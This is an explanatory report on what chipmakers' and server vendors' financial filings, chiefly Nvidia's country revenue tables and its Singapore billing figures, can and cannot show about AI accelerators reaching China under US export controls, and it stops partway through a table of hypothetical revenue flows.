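# What chipmakers' and server vendors' financial filings show about AI chips reaching China

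## How an AI chip is sold and what company accounts record

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is by far the largest seller. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides licence applications. No public register shows where a chip ends up after its first sale.

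Company accounts fill a little of that gap. Publicly traded companies must regularly publish their revenue, partly broken down by country, and analysts, journalists and legislators have searched those breakdowns for signs of chips reaching China. But accounts record sales, which link revenue to a customer who is often several steps away from the person who will use the chip.

"Reaching China" can also mean two things. A server may physically cross the border, or it may stay in, say, Malaysia while a Chinese company rents it and uses it over a network (remote access). Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, and until November 2026 US law treated them very differently.

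### From the foundry to the final user

Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. The processor comes from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant joins processor and memory into one unit, and a server maker builds the units into servers. On Nvidia's new American production line, TSMC makes chips in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL package them, and Foxconn and Wistron, both Taiwanese, assemble the computers in Texas, according to the shareholder letter in the company's annual report (Nvidia, 2026).

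TSMC records revenue when it sells to Nvidia, and the memory maker records revenue from whoever buys the memory. Neither needs to know where the finished server will run. TSMC classifies revenue mainly by where the customer is headquartered, so it counts a processor made for Nvidia as an American sale wherever the processor ends up.

Nvidia then sells the chips to companies that it calls direct customers in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). They include server makers, distributors, cloud companies, AI developers and graphics card makers. Indirect customers get the chips through a direct customer, and they include cloud companies, businesses and public bodies. Nvidia knows whom it bills, where it ships and where the direct customer has its head office. It estimates the rest from purchase orders, product specifications and its internal sales data.

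Nvidia attributes 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers to end customers in the United States and Europe in *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026. It does not assign the other 24% to any place. Taiwanese customers spent $42.3 billion on Nvidia products of all kinds that year, so the unassigned data centre revenue is at most about $10 billion. Some of it could come from end customers in China, but it could equally come from Japan, Taiwan or Saudi Arabia, and the note does not include enough detail to tell.

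Nvidia traces some use of its chips through rented servers, at least when the renter is very large. In the July 2026 report, it estimated that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company could have done so without buying any chips itself. Nvidia has no duty to publish such estimates for smaller renters.

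The server maker then sells the finished machine and records its full price, including the chip, as revenue. The chip's value now appears in two companies' revenue, so adding their sales together counts it twice. In a common exception, some cloud companies buy the chips from Nvidia themselves and pay an outside firm to finish building the servers, and that firm may earn only a fee.

A server may pass through one or two resellers between the server maker and the owner. A reseller knows the delivery address it was given, but is often a private company that publishes little or nothing. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a destination or user for which no one holds a licence. If a reseller diverts servers to Shenzhen, Nvidia's accounts still record an ordinary sale to a server maker, and the server maker's accounts record an ordinary sale to a reseller. Only the reseller's accounts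 would include the Chinese buyer, and the reseller has the strongest motive to hide that sale.

If the last buyer is a cloud company, it records the server as property on its balance sheet and earns rent from it over years. The company should know who its renters are, and some of that information goes to the US government. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a January 2026 rule for licensed sales to China requires exporters to give BIS lists of intended remote users in China and several other countries. These lists do not appear in company accounts.

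### Six places in one order

A single order can involve several countries. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker's Irish subsidiary sells 1,000 accelerators, at $30,000 each, to a server maker with its head office in Taiwan. The invoice goes to the server maker's purchasing office in Singapore, and the chips go to its plant in Mexico. A cloud company buys the finished servers, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to an AI developer in China.

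| Place | In this order | Who has a record of it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling subsidiary | Ireland | The chipmaker, internally |
| Billing location: where the invoice goes | Singapore | The chipmaker and the server maker |
| Shipping location: where the goods go | Mexico | The chipmaker, the carrier and customs |
| Headquarters location: the direct customer's head office | Taiwan | The chipmaker |
| Place of use: where the server runs | Malaysia | The cloud company, and the server maker if it delivers there |
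| Country of the remote user | China | The cloud company |

The selling subsidiary does not appear in the published figures, because a group's accounts cancel sales between its own companies and present the rest as one business. The chipmaker still has to assign the $30 million in revenue to a place. It is Singaporean revenue by billing location, Taiwanese by headquarters, and Mexican by shipping location. None of it counts as Chinese revenue on any of these bases. That is correct as a description of shipment, since no chip went to China, but a Chinese company has the use of all 1,000 chips.

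The headquarters basis can also overstate how much reaches China. If the server maker were Chinese, with the same plant in Mexico and an American cloud company as its customer, the accounts would record $30 million under China for servers that nobody in China owns or uses.

Both errors are possible with Nvidia's figures. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported $7.9 billion of revenue from customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong. It said in the same report that shipments to China of its Hopper data centre products, which include the H200 accelerator, were less than 1% of data centre revenue, which means less than $0.9 billion. Nvidia doesn't break down the other $7 billion, which could include gaming chips and networking equipment, or goods that Chinese companies received in other countries.

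The location of a buyer's headquarters matters in export law as well as in accounting. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips when the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its head office in China. The requirement dates from 17 November 2023 and applies wherever the buyer operates (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026), so an unlicensed sale to such a buyer can break US law even if no chip enters China. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

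### What the accounting standards require

American companies follow ASC 280, the US accounting standard for reporting on segments, the units into which a business divides itself. Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's listed server makers follow local versions of the international standard, IFRS 8. The two standards have nearly the same rules on geographic reporting because the international standard-setter modelled IFRS 8 on the American rules.

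Both standards require a company to report revenue from its home country and from all foreign countries combined. If revenue from a single foreign country is material, the company must report it separately. Neither standard sets a numerical threshold for "material", so in practice management proposes which countries qualify and the auditor accepts or objects. Companies that cannot reasonably produce the figures are exempt.

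More importantly, neither standard defines what it means for revenue to come from a country, so each company chooses a basis and must disclose it. Nvidia used billing location for years, then switched to the location of customers' headquarters in the third quarter of its fiscal 2026, saying this gave a better picture, and recast the earlier years to match. The rules allow both bases. The large Singapore revenue figure that drew so much attention in Nvidia's older accounts resulted from the billing basis.

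On the present basis, Nvidia's table for the July 2026 quarter has lines for the United States, Taiwan, China and "Other". "Other", which includes Singapore, Malaysia, Japan, the Gulf states and the whole of Europe, came to $1.3 billion out of $96.2 billion, or just over 1%. Far more than 1% of Nvidia's chips run in those places, and they got there through direct customers with head offices elsewhere.

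The standards also do not require companies to break down revenue by both product and country. Companies define their segments by how their chief decision-maker views the business, and Nvidia has two, Compute & Networking and Graphics. Its country table combines them, so a reader can learn how much of the China revenue came from accelerators only if the report mentions it elsewhere.

If a single customer accounts for 10% or more of a company's revenue, the company must disclose this, how much the customer spent, and which segment it bought from. Companies under common control generally count as one customer. The seller does not have to name the customer, and Nvidia does not. In fiscal 2026, one unnamed direct customer made up 22% of Nvidia's revenue and another made up 14%.

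Nvidia's revenue that year was $215.9 billion, so a customer could have bought $21 billion of chips without reaching the 10 percent threshold for disclosure. No plausible smuggler buys close to that much. The rule is meant to warn investors when a business depends on a few buyers, and it is nearly useless for finding a suspicious one.

### Annual reports, quarterly reports and results announcements

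A company listed in the United States files an annual report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The report contains the full accounts with their notes, a discussion by management and a list of risks. An outside auditor gives an opinion on the accounts and notes, including the country table, but not on management's discussion or the letter to shareholders. The auditor checks whether Nvidia applied its chosen basis properly and whether the figures are free of material error, but does not trace where the chips end up.

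The quarterly report, on Form 10-Q, is shorter and unaudited, although accountants carry out a lighter review. ASC 280 requires the country table only once a year, but Nvidia also publishes one each quarter, so readers can compare its sales with the dates of export controls. Some of the most useful statements are in the management discussion, including Nvidia's statement about Hopper shipments to China and an account of what became of its H200 licences.

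The results announcement comes first and has the least detail. Nvidia sends it to the SEC on Form 8-K, under an item reserved for results. According to the summary in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the announcement of 17 November 2026 gave revenue of $115.8 billion, a split by type of customer and a forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter, which assumed no data centre compute revenue from China. The forecast could still include sales of networking equipment and gaming chips there. The finance chief's commentary, published with the results, can be more specific about products. In November 2025 Nvidia described its quarterly sales of the H20, an accelerator it had designed for the Chinese market, as "insignificant". The country table normally appears later, in the quarterly report.

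American media reported in November 2026 that the SEC was looking into Nvidia's accounting practices. The inquiry was at an early stage, its precise focus was unknown and it could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is a reason to watch for corrections but not yet a reason to discard the geographic figures, though what those figures measure is a larger problem.

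### Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), so almost all of it fell in 2025. The quarters run roughly from February to April, May to July, August to October and November to January.

The first quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ended on 26 April 2026 and the second on 26 July. The third ended on 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The fourth runs until 31 January 2027 and has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Because of the extra week, the fourth-quarter forecast of $130 billion is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue but only about 4% above it per week.

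Quarter labels also cause confusion. OpenCapital, a site that republishes company filings, lists Nvidia's report for the quarter ending 26 July 2026 under the third calendar quarter of 2026, although about 70% of that period fell before 1 July. Samsung and SK Hynix report by calendar quarter, so comparisons of their memory sales with Nvidia's chip sales always cover periods about a month apart.

### The controls and their dates

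The export rules changed repeatedly while these accounts were coming out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original rule of October 2022. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to memory. The government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence for the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for some sales. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200. It now considers applications case by case, provided that the exporter certifies sufficient supply in the United States, has a third party test the chips there and puts safeguards on remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*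 explains. Exporters have shipped few chips under these licences, partly because the Chinese government restricted purchases.

| Date | Control | Nvidia's fiscal quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China | Third quarter of fiscal 2023 |
| October 2023, with the headquarters test from 17 November | Wider controls, which also reach Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad | Published in the third quarter of fiscal 2024; headquarters test from the fourth |
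| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | First quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 |

The right-hand column shows why a control and its effect can appear in different reports. The H20 requirement came in the last weeks of the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments in that quarter, but the next report was the first to cover a full quarter of sales under the requirement.

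The rule of 19 November 2026 concerns the end of the sales chain, which company accounts cover least well. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore rent accelerators in a third country even if sending them to China required a licence. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gave the new rule's aim as bringing remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipment.

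Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The invented order of 1,000 chips would exceed it if they were H200s and the Chinese developer rented them all. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the servers between two sites that work as one system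 would not bring the order under the threshold.

The rule also applies if a data centre's customers change after it buys the chips. If it bought them for local customers and takes on a large Chinese renter two years later, a subsequent re-export or transfer of the chips can need a licence. BIS also added a licence requirement for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parents, provided that the exporter reports the sales. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so the status of existing rentals may be open to argument for some time.

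None of this changes ASC 280 or IFRS 8, so a chipmaker's revenue table will look the same. Exporters now have a strong reason to ask who will rent the servers they sell, but the answers will go into compliance files and licence applications. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold need a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, if they want to continue. That deadline falls in the first quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2028.

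## Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore

For about two years, Nvidia's table of revenue by country had a line for Singapore, which critics cited more than any other figure as a sign that AI chips were reaching China. Nvidia attributed $10.156 billion, or 22% of its revenue, to Singapore in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 27 July 2025, second only to the United States. Singapore has about six million people and limited land and power for data centres, so it could not have used that many chips itself.

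Nvidia was then sorting revenue by billing location. This explains how a small country could have such a large revenue figure, but not why so many customers wanted their invoices sent there or where their chips went. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that technology companies put their billing and purchasing offices in Singapore because of its tax treaties, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026).

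### The figures from 2023 to 2025

Nvidia was reporting sales billed to Singapore separately by the quarter that ended in October 2023, and later reports give comparison figures for the two quarters before it. The annual reports give only full-year totals, so the figures below for the two January quarters are the full-year total minus the first nine months: $6.8 billion minus $4.5 billion in fiscal 2024, and $23.7 billion minus $17.4 billion in fiscal 2025.

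| Quarter to | Billed to Singapore ($ billion) | Nvidia's total revenue ($ billion) | Singapore's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 10.6% |
| July 2023 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 7.7% |
| October 2023 | 2.7 | 18.1 | 14.9% |
| January 2024 | 2.3 | 22.1 | 10.5% |
| April 2024 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 15.5% |
| July 2024 | 5.6 | 30.0 | 18.7% |
| October 2024 | 7.7 | 35.1 | 21.9% |
| January 2025 | 6.3 | 39.3 | 16.1% |
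| April 2025 | 9.0 | 44.1 | 20.5% |
| July 2025 | 10.2 | 46.7 | 21.7% |

Nvidia's Singapore revenue grew about tenfold between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, from $2 billion to $23 billion, while its total revenue grew a little under fivefold, from $27 billion to $130.5 billion. Senator Dave McCormick cited the Singapore figures at the December 2026 hearing and said, correctly, that revenue there had grown about twice as fast as the company as a whole.

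Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore did not rise steadily. They fell in the quarter to January 2024 and again a year later. Chen's *Nvidia's global chessboard* puts the second drop at 18%, in a quarter when Nvidia's total sales rose 12%. If sales billed to Singapore measured smuggling, smuggling would have shrunk by almost a fifth just as Nvidia had more to sell, then grown by more than 40% in the next three months. A change in the orders of a few very large customers is a simpler explanation. In the quarter to July 2025, one unnamed direct customer accounted for 23% of Nvidia's revenue, more than all the sales billed to Singapore. A customer of that size could double or halve the Singapore figure by changing its billing address.

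Neither Nvidia nor Singapore's government has published a breakdown that would confirm this. Both have explained why the sales billed to Singapore were large, but they have said much less about why those sales grew so quickly after 2022.

Data websites can show different figures for Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore because the figures cover different periods. For July 2025, a reader could find $10.2 billion (the quarter), $19.2 billion (the half-year) or $33.2 billion (the previous twelve months), all of which are correct. Singapore's share of revenue also depends on the period. When Singapore became a political issue in early 2025, its share was 22% in the latest quarterly report, 18% for the fiscal year that Nvidia was about to report, and 16% for the last quarter of that year.

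Nvidia's fiscal years are also easy to confuse with calendar years. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts, gave the American share of Nvidia's revenue as 47% "in 2024", using the figure for Nvidia's fiscal 2025. That label is reasonable because most of the fiscal year fell in 2024, but anyone who matches it to fiscal 2024 in Nvidia's own tables will be off by a year.

The worst error is to join figures from before and after Nvidia changed its method. Nvidia dropped the Singapore line in its next quarterly report, when it began sorting customers by headquarters (Rogelberg 2026, *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*). A database that joins the two series will show sales to Singapore falling from $10.2 billion to nothing in three months, although no such fall took place.

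### How the footnote changed

Nvidia attached a disclaimer explaining the Singapore figure and rewrote it several times. An anonymous analyst who posts as kakashiii111 had been questioning the figure since December 2023. The analyst writes in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship* that Nvidia first added the disclaimer in a first-quarter report in 2024, after such questions.

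In its reports for the quarters to July and October 2024, Nvidia said that most shipments connected with Singapore revenue went elsewhere and that "shipments to Singapore were insignificant". "Insignificant" has no fixed meaning, and Singapore revenue had reached $7.7 billion by the October quarter.

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, published in February 2025, Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing, that its products almost always went elsewhere, and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. News reports disagreed about what the 2% referred to. NBC Miami (2025) gave the amount as about $473 million, which is 2% of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore. Voronoi took it as 2% of Nvidia's total revenue, which is the natural reading. Nvidia (2025) reported total revenue of $130.5 billion for the year, so the upper limit on shipments to Singapore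 is $2.6 billion, more than five times NBC Miami's figure, though actual shipments could have been much lower.

The annual report also gave the table a new heading, "Geographic Revenue based upon Customer Billing Location". kakashiii111 accused Nvidia and its auditor, PwC, of inventing a definition to get around the disclosure rules. The accusation is unfounded, because Nvidia had already said in its reports for July and October 2024 that the table used billing location, and the accounting standard lets the company choose the basis. The new heading made that basis more obvious. But kakashiii111 was right that investors still could not learn where the products went.

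Nvidia changed the footnote again in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to April 2025. It kept the sentence about centralised invoicing but replaced the share of shipments with a statement that over 99% of certain data centre revenue billed to Singapore was for orders from companies based in the United States. Nvidia made the same statement for the quarter to July 2025 and for the half-year, and then dropped the Singapore line.

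At the December 2026 hearing, Huang told the senators that "It has never been 22 percent" and that a small city state could not possibly be 20% of Nvidia's business. He was almost certainly right if he meant the share of chips that went to Singapore. But Nvidia itself had reported 22% in its filing and explained the figure in a footnote. The senators were reading the figure correctly, though they sometimes inferred too much from it.

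### The suspicion of diversion in early 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025. The model performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and many people in Washington wanted to know which chips DeepSeek had used and how it got them. *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties* (Chee, 2026) recounts media reports from that month that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through countries such as Singapore.

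The Singapore figure fitted this suspicion well. The United States had restricted direct sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore then grew tenfold, though the country could not be using the chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek turned out to have a model that seemed to need a lot of them. kakashiii111 had been making most of this argument for over a year, but it reached a much larger audience because of DeepSeek.

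At the end of January, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, wrote to Mike Waltz, then the president's national security adviser. They asked the administration to consider strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless those countries acted to stop chips moving through their territory to China. In April the committee wrote to Nvidia to ask about its customers in China and Southeast Asia.

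Neither DeepSeek's success nor the growth in Nvidia's Singapore billings establishes that chips were smuggled to China. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 accelerators, which Nvidia had designed for China and could sell there without a licence until late 2023. DeepSeek may have had other chips as well, but smuggled chips are not needed to explain its model. A Singapore invoice shows only where the customer's purchasing office is. American cloud companies were buying huge numbers of accelerators in the same two years, so Nvidia's Singapore sales would also have grown very fast if they consisted of those companies' orders.

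Singapore's trade ministry replied in early February, citing Nvidia as saying that many customers used their Singapore offices to buy chips for products going to the United States and other Western countries. Nvidia added that it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any export-controlled products from Singapore. Neither statement included a figure.

The first figure came later that month from Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry. According to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025), Tan said that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's total revenue, and that the rest of the revenue billed there involved no shipment into the country. About a week later came Nvidia's figure of less than 2%, which is compatible with Tan's lower limit. Tan's limit equals $1.3 billion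 of fiscal 2025 revenue, or about one-eighteenth of the amount billed to Singapore.

The simplest version of the theory, that Singapore received a fifth of Nvidia's products and sent them on to China, was therefore wrong, but three other possibilities remained.

Some of the chips that did arrive may have gone on to China. At $30,000 each, $1.3 billion would buy about 43,000 accelerators, which is a small part of Nvidia's sales but a lot of chips for one Chinese company. But much of the revenue was probably for other products, and Singapore has data centres of its own.

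Chips could also reach Singapore inside servers. If Nvidia ships accelerators to a factory in Taiwan and the server maker then sends finished machines to Singapore, Nvidia's own shipments to Singapore don't include those chips. This matters because known cases tend to involve servers, including the one in which Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud at the end of February 2025.

Finally, goods that never enter Singapore can still go to China. A company could be invoiced in Singapore and have the servers delivered to Malaysia, and someone could send them on from there. Tan's figure would still be accurate, but it would not show the route. The February 2025 replies included figures for deliveries to Singapore, but for deliveries elsewhere they included only Nvidia's general description of what "many" customers did.

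### What the 99% statement covers

Nvidia's statement of May 2025 was a better answer because it concerned who was buying. Nvidia reported that 99% of "controlled Data Center compute revenue billed to Singapore" came from "orders from U.S.-based customers", so the figure does not cover all revenue billed to Singapore.

Nvidia did not publish how much of the Singapore line was controlled data centre compute. Even if all of it was, customers based outside the United States accounted for less than 1% of the line, or under $90 million for the quarter to April 2025 and under $102 million for the quarter to July. They therefore bought less than $192 million of controlled accelerators through Singapore invoices in six months, out of the line's $19.2 billion total. At $30,000 each, that would be at most about 6,400 chips.

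The statement is strong evidence against one kind of diversion, because it would have been false if shell companies in Singapore had been buying billions of dollars of restricted accelerators directly from Nvidia. It appeared only in unaudited quarterly reports, but a false statement there would still expose Nvidia to action by the SEC and by investors.

The limit is much less useful for other products. Nvidia used "controlled" to mean products that meet the technical definitions in two US export categories, 3A090.a and 4A090.a. Its April report listed examples, including the A100, H100, H200, B200 and GB200. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits the H20, which fell below the categories' performance thresholds and did not need a licence until April 2025.

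kakashiii111 argued that Chinese companies had bought at least $1 billion of H20s through subsidiaries in Singapore in the quarter to April 2025. The reasoning was that the Singapore line had grown by about $1.5 billion more than usual. That is thin evidence, because the line often moved by more than a billion dollars from one quarter to the next.

Comparing two quarters gives the guess somewhat better support. In the April quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and billed $5.5 billion to China for all products. In the July quarter, it sold no H20s to customers based in China but still billed $2.8 billion there. If China's purchases of other products were about the same in both quarters, only about $2.7 billion of the April H20 sales were billed to China, and the other $1.9 billion was billed elsewhere. Singapore is an obvious candidate, but the filings don't establish it, and China's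 other purchases could easily have changed between quarters. Nvidia made these sales before it needed a licence to ship H20s to China, so even if Chinese companies were billed for them in Singapore, that wouldn't be evidence of smuggling.

The 99% statement also doesn't cover gaming cards or networking equipment. In an article meant to correct talk of diversion, Wccftech pointed out that the Singapore line included gaming and other products, but their inclusion also makes the 99% statement less reassuring. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything except data centre compute was $12.9 billion in the July quarter, more than the entire Singapore line. Most of the line could therefore in theory have been such products for customers from anywhere, and the 99% statement would still be true. This is very unlikely, because companies that order thousands of accelerators usually also buy the networking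 equipment to connect them. But Nvidia never gave an equivalent percentage for the whole line.

Nvidia's 99% figure also covers only February through July 2025. The suspicion about DeepSeek concerned chips it would have needed before January 2025, and the filings from those earlier quarters had no equivalent statement.

Nvidia also did not say whether "U.S.-based" customers include the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It reported that 53% of its April-quarter revenue came from customers outside the United States, but it calculated that share by billing location, so an American company with a Singapore invoice counted as foreign. kakashiii111 argued that the 53% contradicted Nvidia's statement about its Singapore customers, because if they were nearly all American, American customers would make up 68% of revenue and foreign customers only 32%. Both figures can be correct, since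 32% is what the foreign share would be if Nvidia's table sorted the same sales by the customer's home country.

The biggest gap is that the customer may not be the user. If an American server maker buys accelerators through its Singapore office and a reseller later diverts the finished servers to China, Nvidia's sale still counts toward the 99%. A sale to an American cloud company that rents the chips to a Chinese developer counts too, though the rental may be legal and the chips may never enter China.

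Rogelberg reports that Huang had said in the past that there was no evidence of smuggling. But by December 2026 he had told the Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Other companies build and sell those computers, so this admission and the 99% statement could both be true.

Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore may leave out business such as that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. Megaspeed records show $13 billion of Nvidia deals with a unit of Alibaba and a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker, according to The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* (2026). When a company buys through a supplier, Nvidia invoices the supplier or someone further up the chain.

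Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee, asked Nvidia for figures on its revenue from Singapore, Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries, and for separate figures on the chips it had sold or shipped there. Huang agreed to provide both. For Nvidia's own deliveries, shipment figures by country would fill the gap left by Tan's 2025 reply, but they would not show where the chips went after reaching a server maker.

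### What the Singapore subsidiary's accounts would measure

Nvidia's subsidiary in Singapore has also attracted suspicion. kakashiii111 pointed out in February 2025 that it was one of only three subsidiaries Nvidia had named as significant, although the analyst knew of no special research or operations there. A large revenue figure in such a subsidiary's own accounts could easily look like the true size of Nvidia's business in Singapore.

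If the subsidiary hypothetically recorded $100 billion of sales to outside customers in fiscal 2026, that would be 46% of the $215.9 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the whole group that year. Compared with the 22% that caused so much trouble in 2025, this share could look like proof that Nvidia had been hiding the scale of its Singapore sales.

But the two figures would measure different things. The subsidiary's accounts would cover sales made by the Singapore company, while the old line in Nvidia's table recorded sales that any Nvidia company invoiced to customers in Singapore. If the Singapore subsidiary sells accelerators to a server maker and sends the invoice to Taipei, the sale is part of the $100 billion but counts as Taiwanese revenue on the billing basis. If Nvidia's American parent company sells to a cloud company's purchasing office in Singapore, the sale counts as Singapore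 billing but doesn't appear in the subsidiary's accounts.

Nvidia billed $19.2 billion to Singapore in the first half of fiscal 2026. For the full-year figure to reach $100 billion, it would have had to bill another $81 billion there in the second half, or 65% of the group's revenue for those six months. Singapore's share of revenue had never been above 22%. If it had stayed at 21%, the full-year figure would have been about $45 billion.

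A subsidiary's profit would not reveal where the chips went either. Multinational companies often have sales subsidiaries buy products from another company in the group at nearly the price customers pay, which leaves the subsidiary with little profit. These internal prices affect which country taxes the profit, but the subsidiary's margin would be the same whether the servers ended up in Texas or Shenzhen.

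## Nvidia's switch to customer headquarters and the restated China figures

Nvidia last published a Singapore figure in its report for the quarter to July 2025. In the next report, for the quarter to 26 October 2025, it sorted customers by where they are headquartered and cut the table to four lines: the United States ($39.2 billion), Taiwan ($13.8 billion), China including Hong Kong ($3.0 billion) and "Other" ($1.1 billion).

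In a footnote, Nvidia said customer headquarters gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue" than billing location, which often reflected only where a customer centralised its invoices. It also warned that end customers and shipping locations may differ from headquarters. The new table, like the old one, therefore doesn't show where the chips went.

Nvidia restated earlier periods by customer headquarters, so readers can compare two geographic breakdowns of the same sales.

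The drop in Nvidia's reported share of revenue from customers outside the United States came entirely from its switch to sorting revenue by customer headquarters. That share was 50% in the July 2025 report and 31% in the October one, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). Nvidia later gave the July 2025 share on the new basis as 30%, so the foreign share hardly changed between the two reports.

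The headquarters figures also show that companies based in Singapore accounted for at most a small part of Nvidia's Singapore invoices. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to Singapore. On the headquarters basis, its "Other" line for that quarter is only $959 million, and this line includes every customer with a head office in Singapore, Malaysia, Japan or Europe. At least $9.2 billion of the Singapore invoices must therefore have gone to companies that Nvidia regards as American, Taiwanese or Chinese.

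### Fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 on both bases

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 broke down revenue by customers' billing location. A year later, Nvidia restated the fiscal 2025 figures by the location of customers' headquarters. The table below combines Taiwan and the other countries in one line, calculated by subtracting the remaining lines from the total.

| Fiscal 2025, $ billion | By billing location | By headquarters | Difference |
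|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no separate line | −23.7 |
| Taiwan and all other countries | 28.4 | 28.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

Classifying revenue by customer headquarters instead of billing location raises Nvidia's China figure by 46% and China's share of revenue from 13% to 19%. The difference is smaller for fiscal 2024, when China revenue was $10.3 billion by billing location and $12.3 billion by headquarters.

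Between the two years, Nvidia's China revenue grew by 103% when counted by customer headquarters but by only 66% when counted by billing location. The company's total revenue grew by 114%. Sales to Chinese companies therefore nearly kept pace with the rest of Nvidia's business after the wider controls of October 2023, although the old table, based on billing location, made it look as if China was quickly becoming less important to the company. Many of these sales, such as those of the H20, needed no licence at the time.

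It is tempting to read the difference column as a list of transfers. Singapore loses $23.7 billion, the United States gains $16.2 billion and China gains $7.9 billion, so it looks as if about a third of the Singapore invoices belonged to Chinese buyers. The figures do not support this, because each difference is a net amount:

Difference for China = (sales to Chinese companies billed outside China) − (sales to foreign companies billed in China)

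Nvidia didn't publish either of the amounts on the right. The second amount can't be negative, so Nvidia must have billed Chinese companies for at least $7.9 billion outside China in fiscal 2025, and at least $2.0 billion in fiscal 2024. Those invoices could have gone to Singapore, Taiwan, the United States or anywhere else outside China.

Three invented sets of flows show how little the totals settle. All of them produce exactly the published figures on both bases.

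| Flow, fiscal 2025, $ billion | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billed to Singapore, Chinese customer | 7.9 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Billed to Singapore, American customer | 15.8 | 16.2 | 11.7 |
| Billed to Singapore, customer from Taiwan or elsewhere | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
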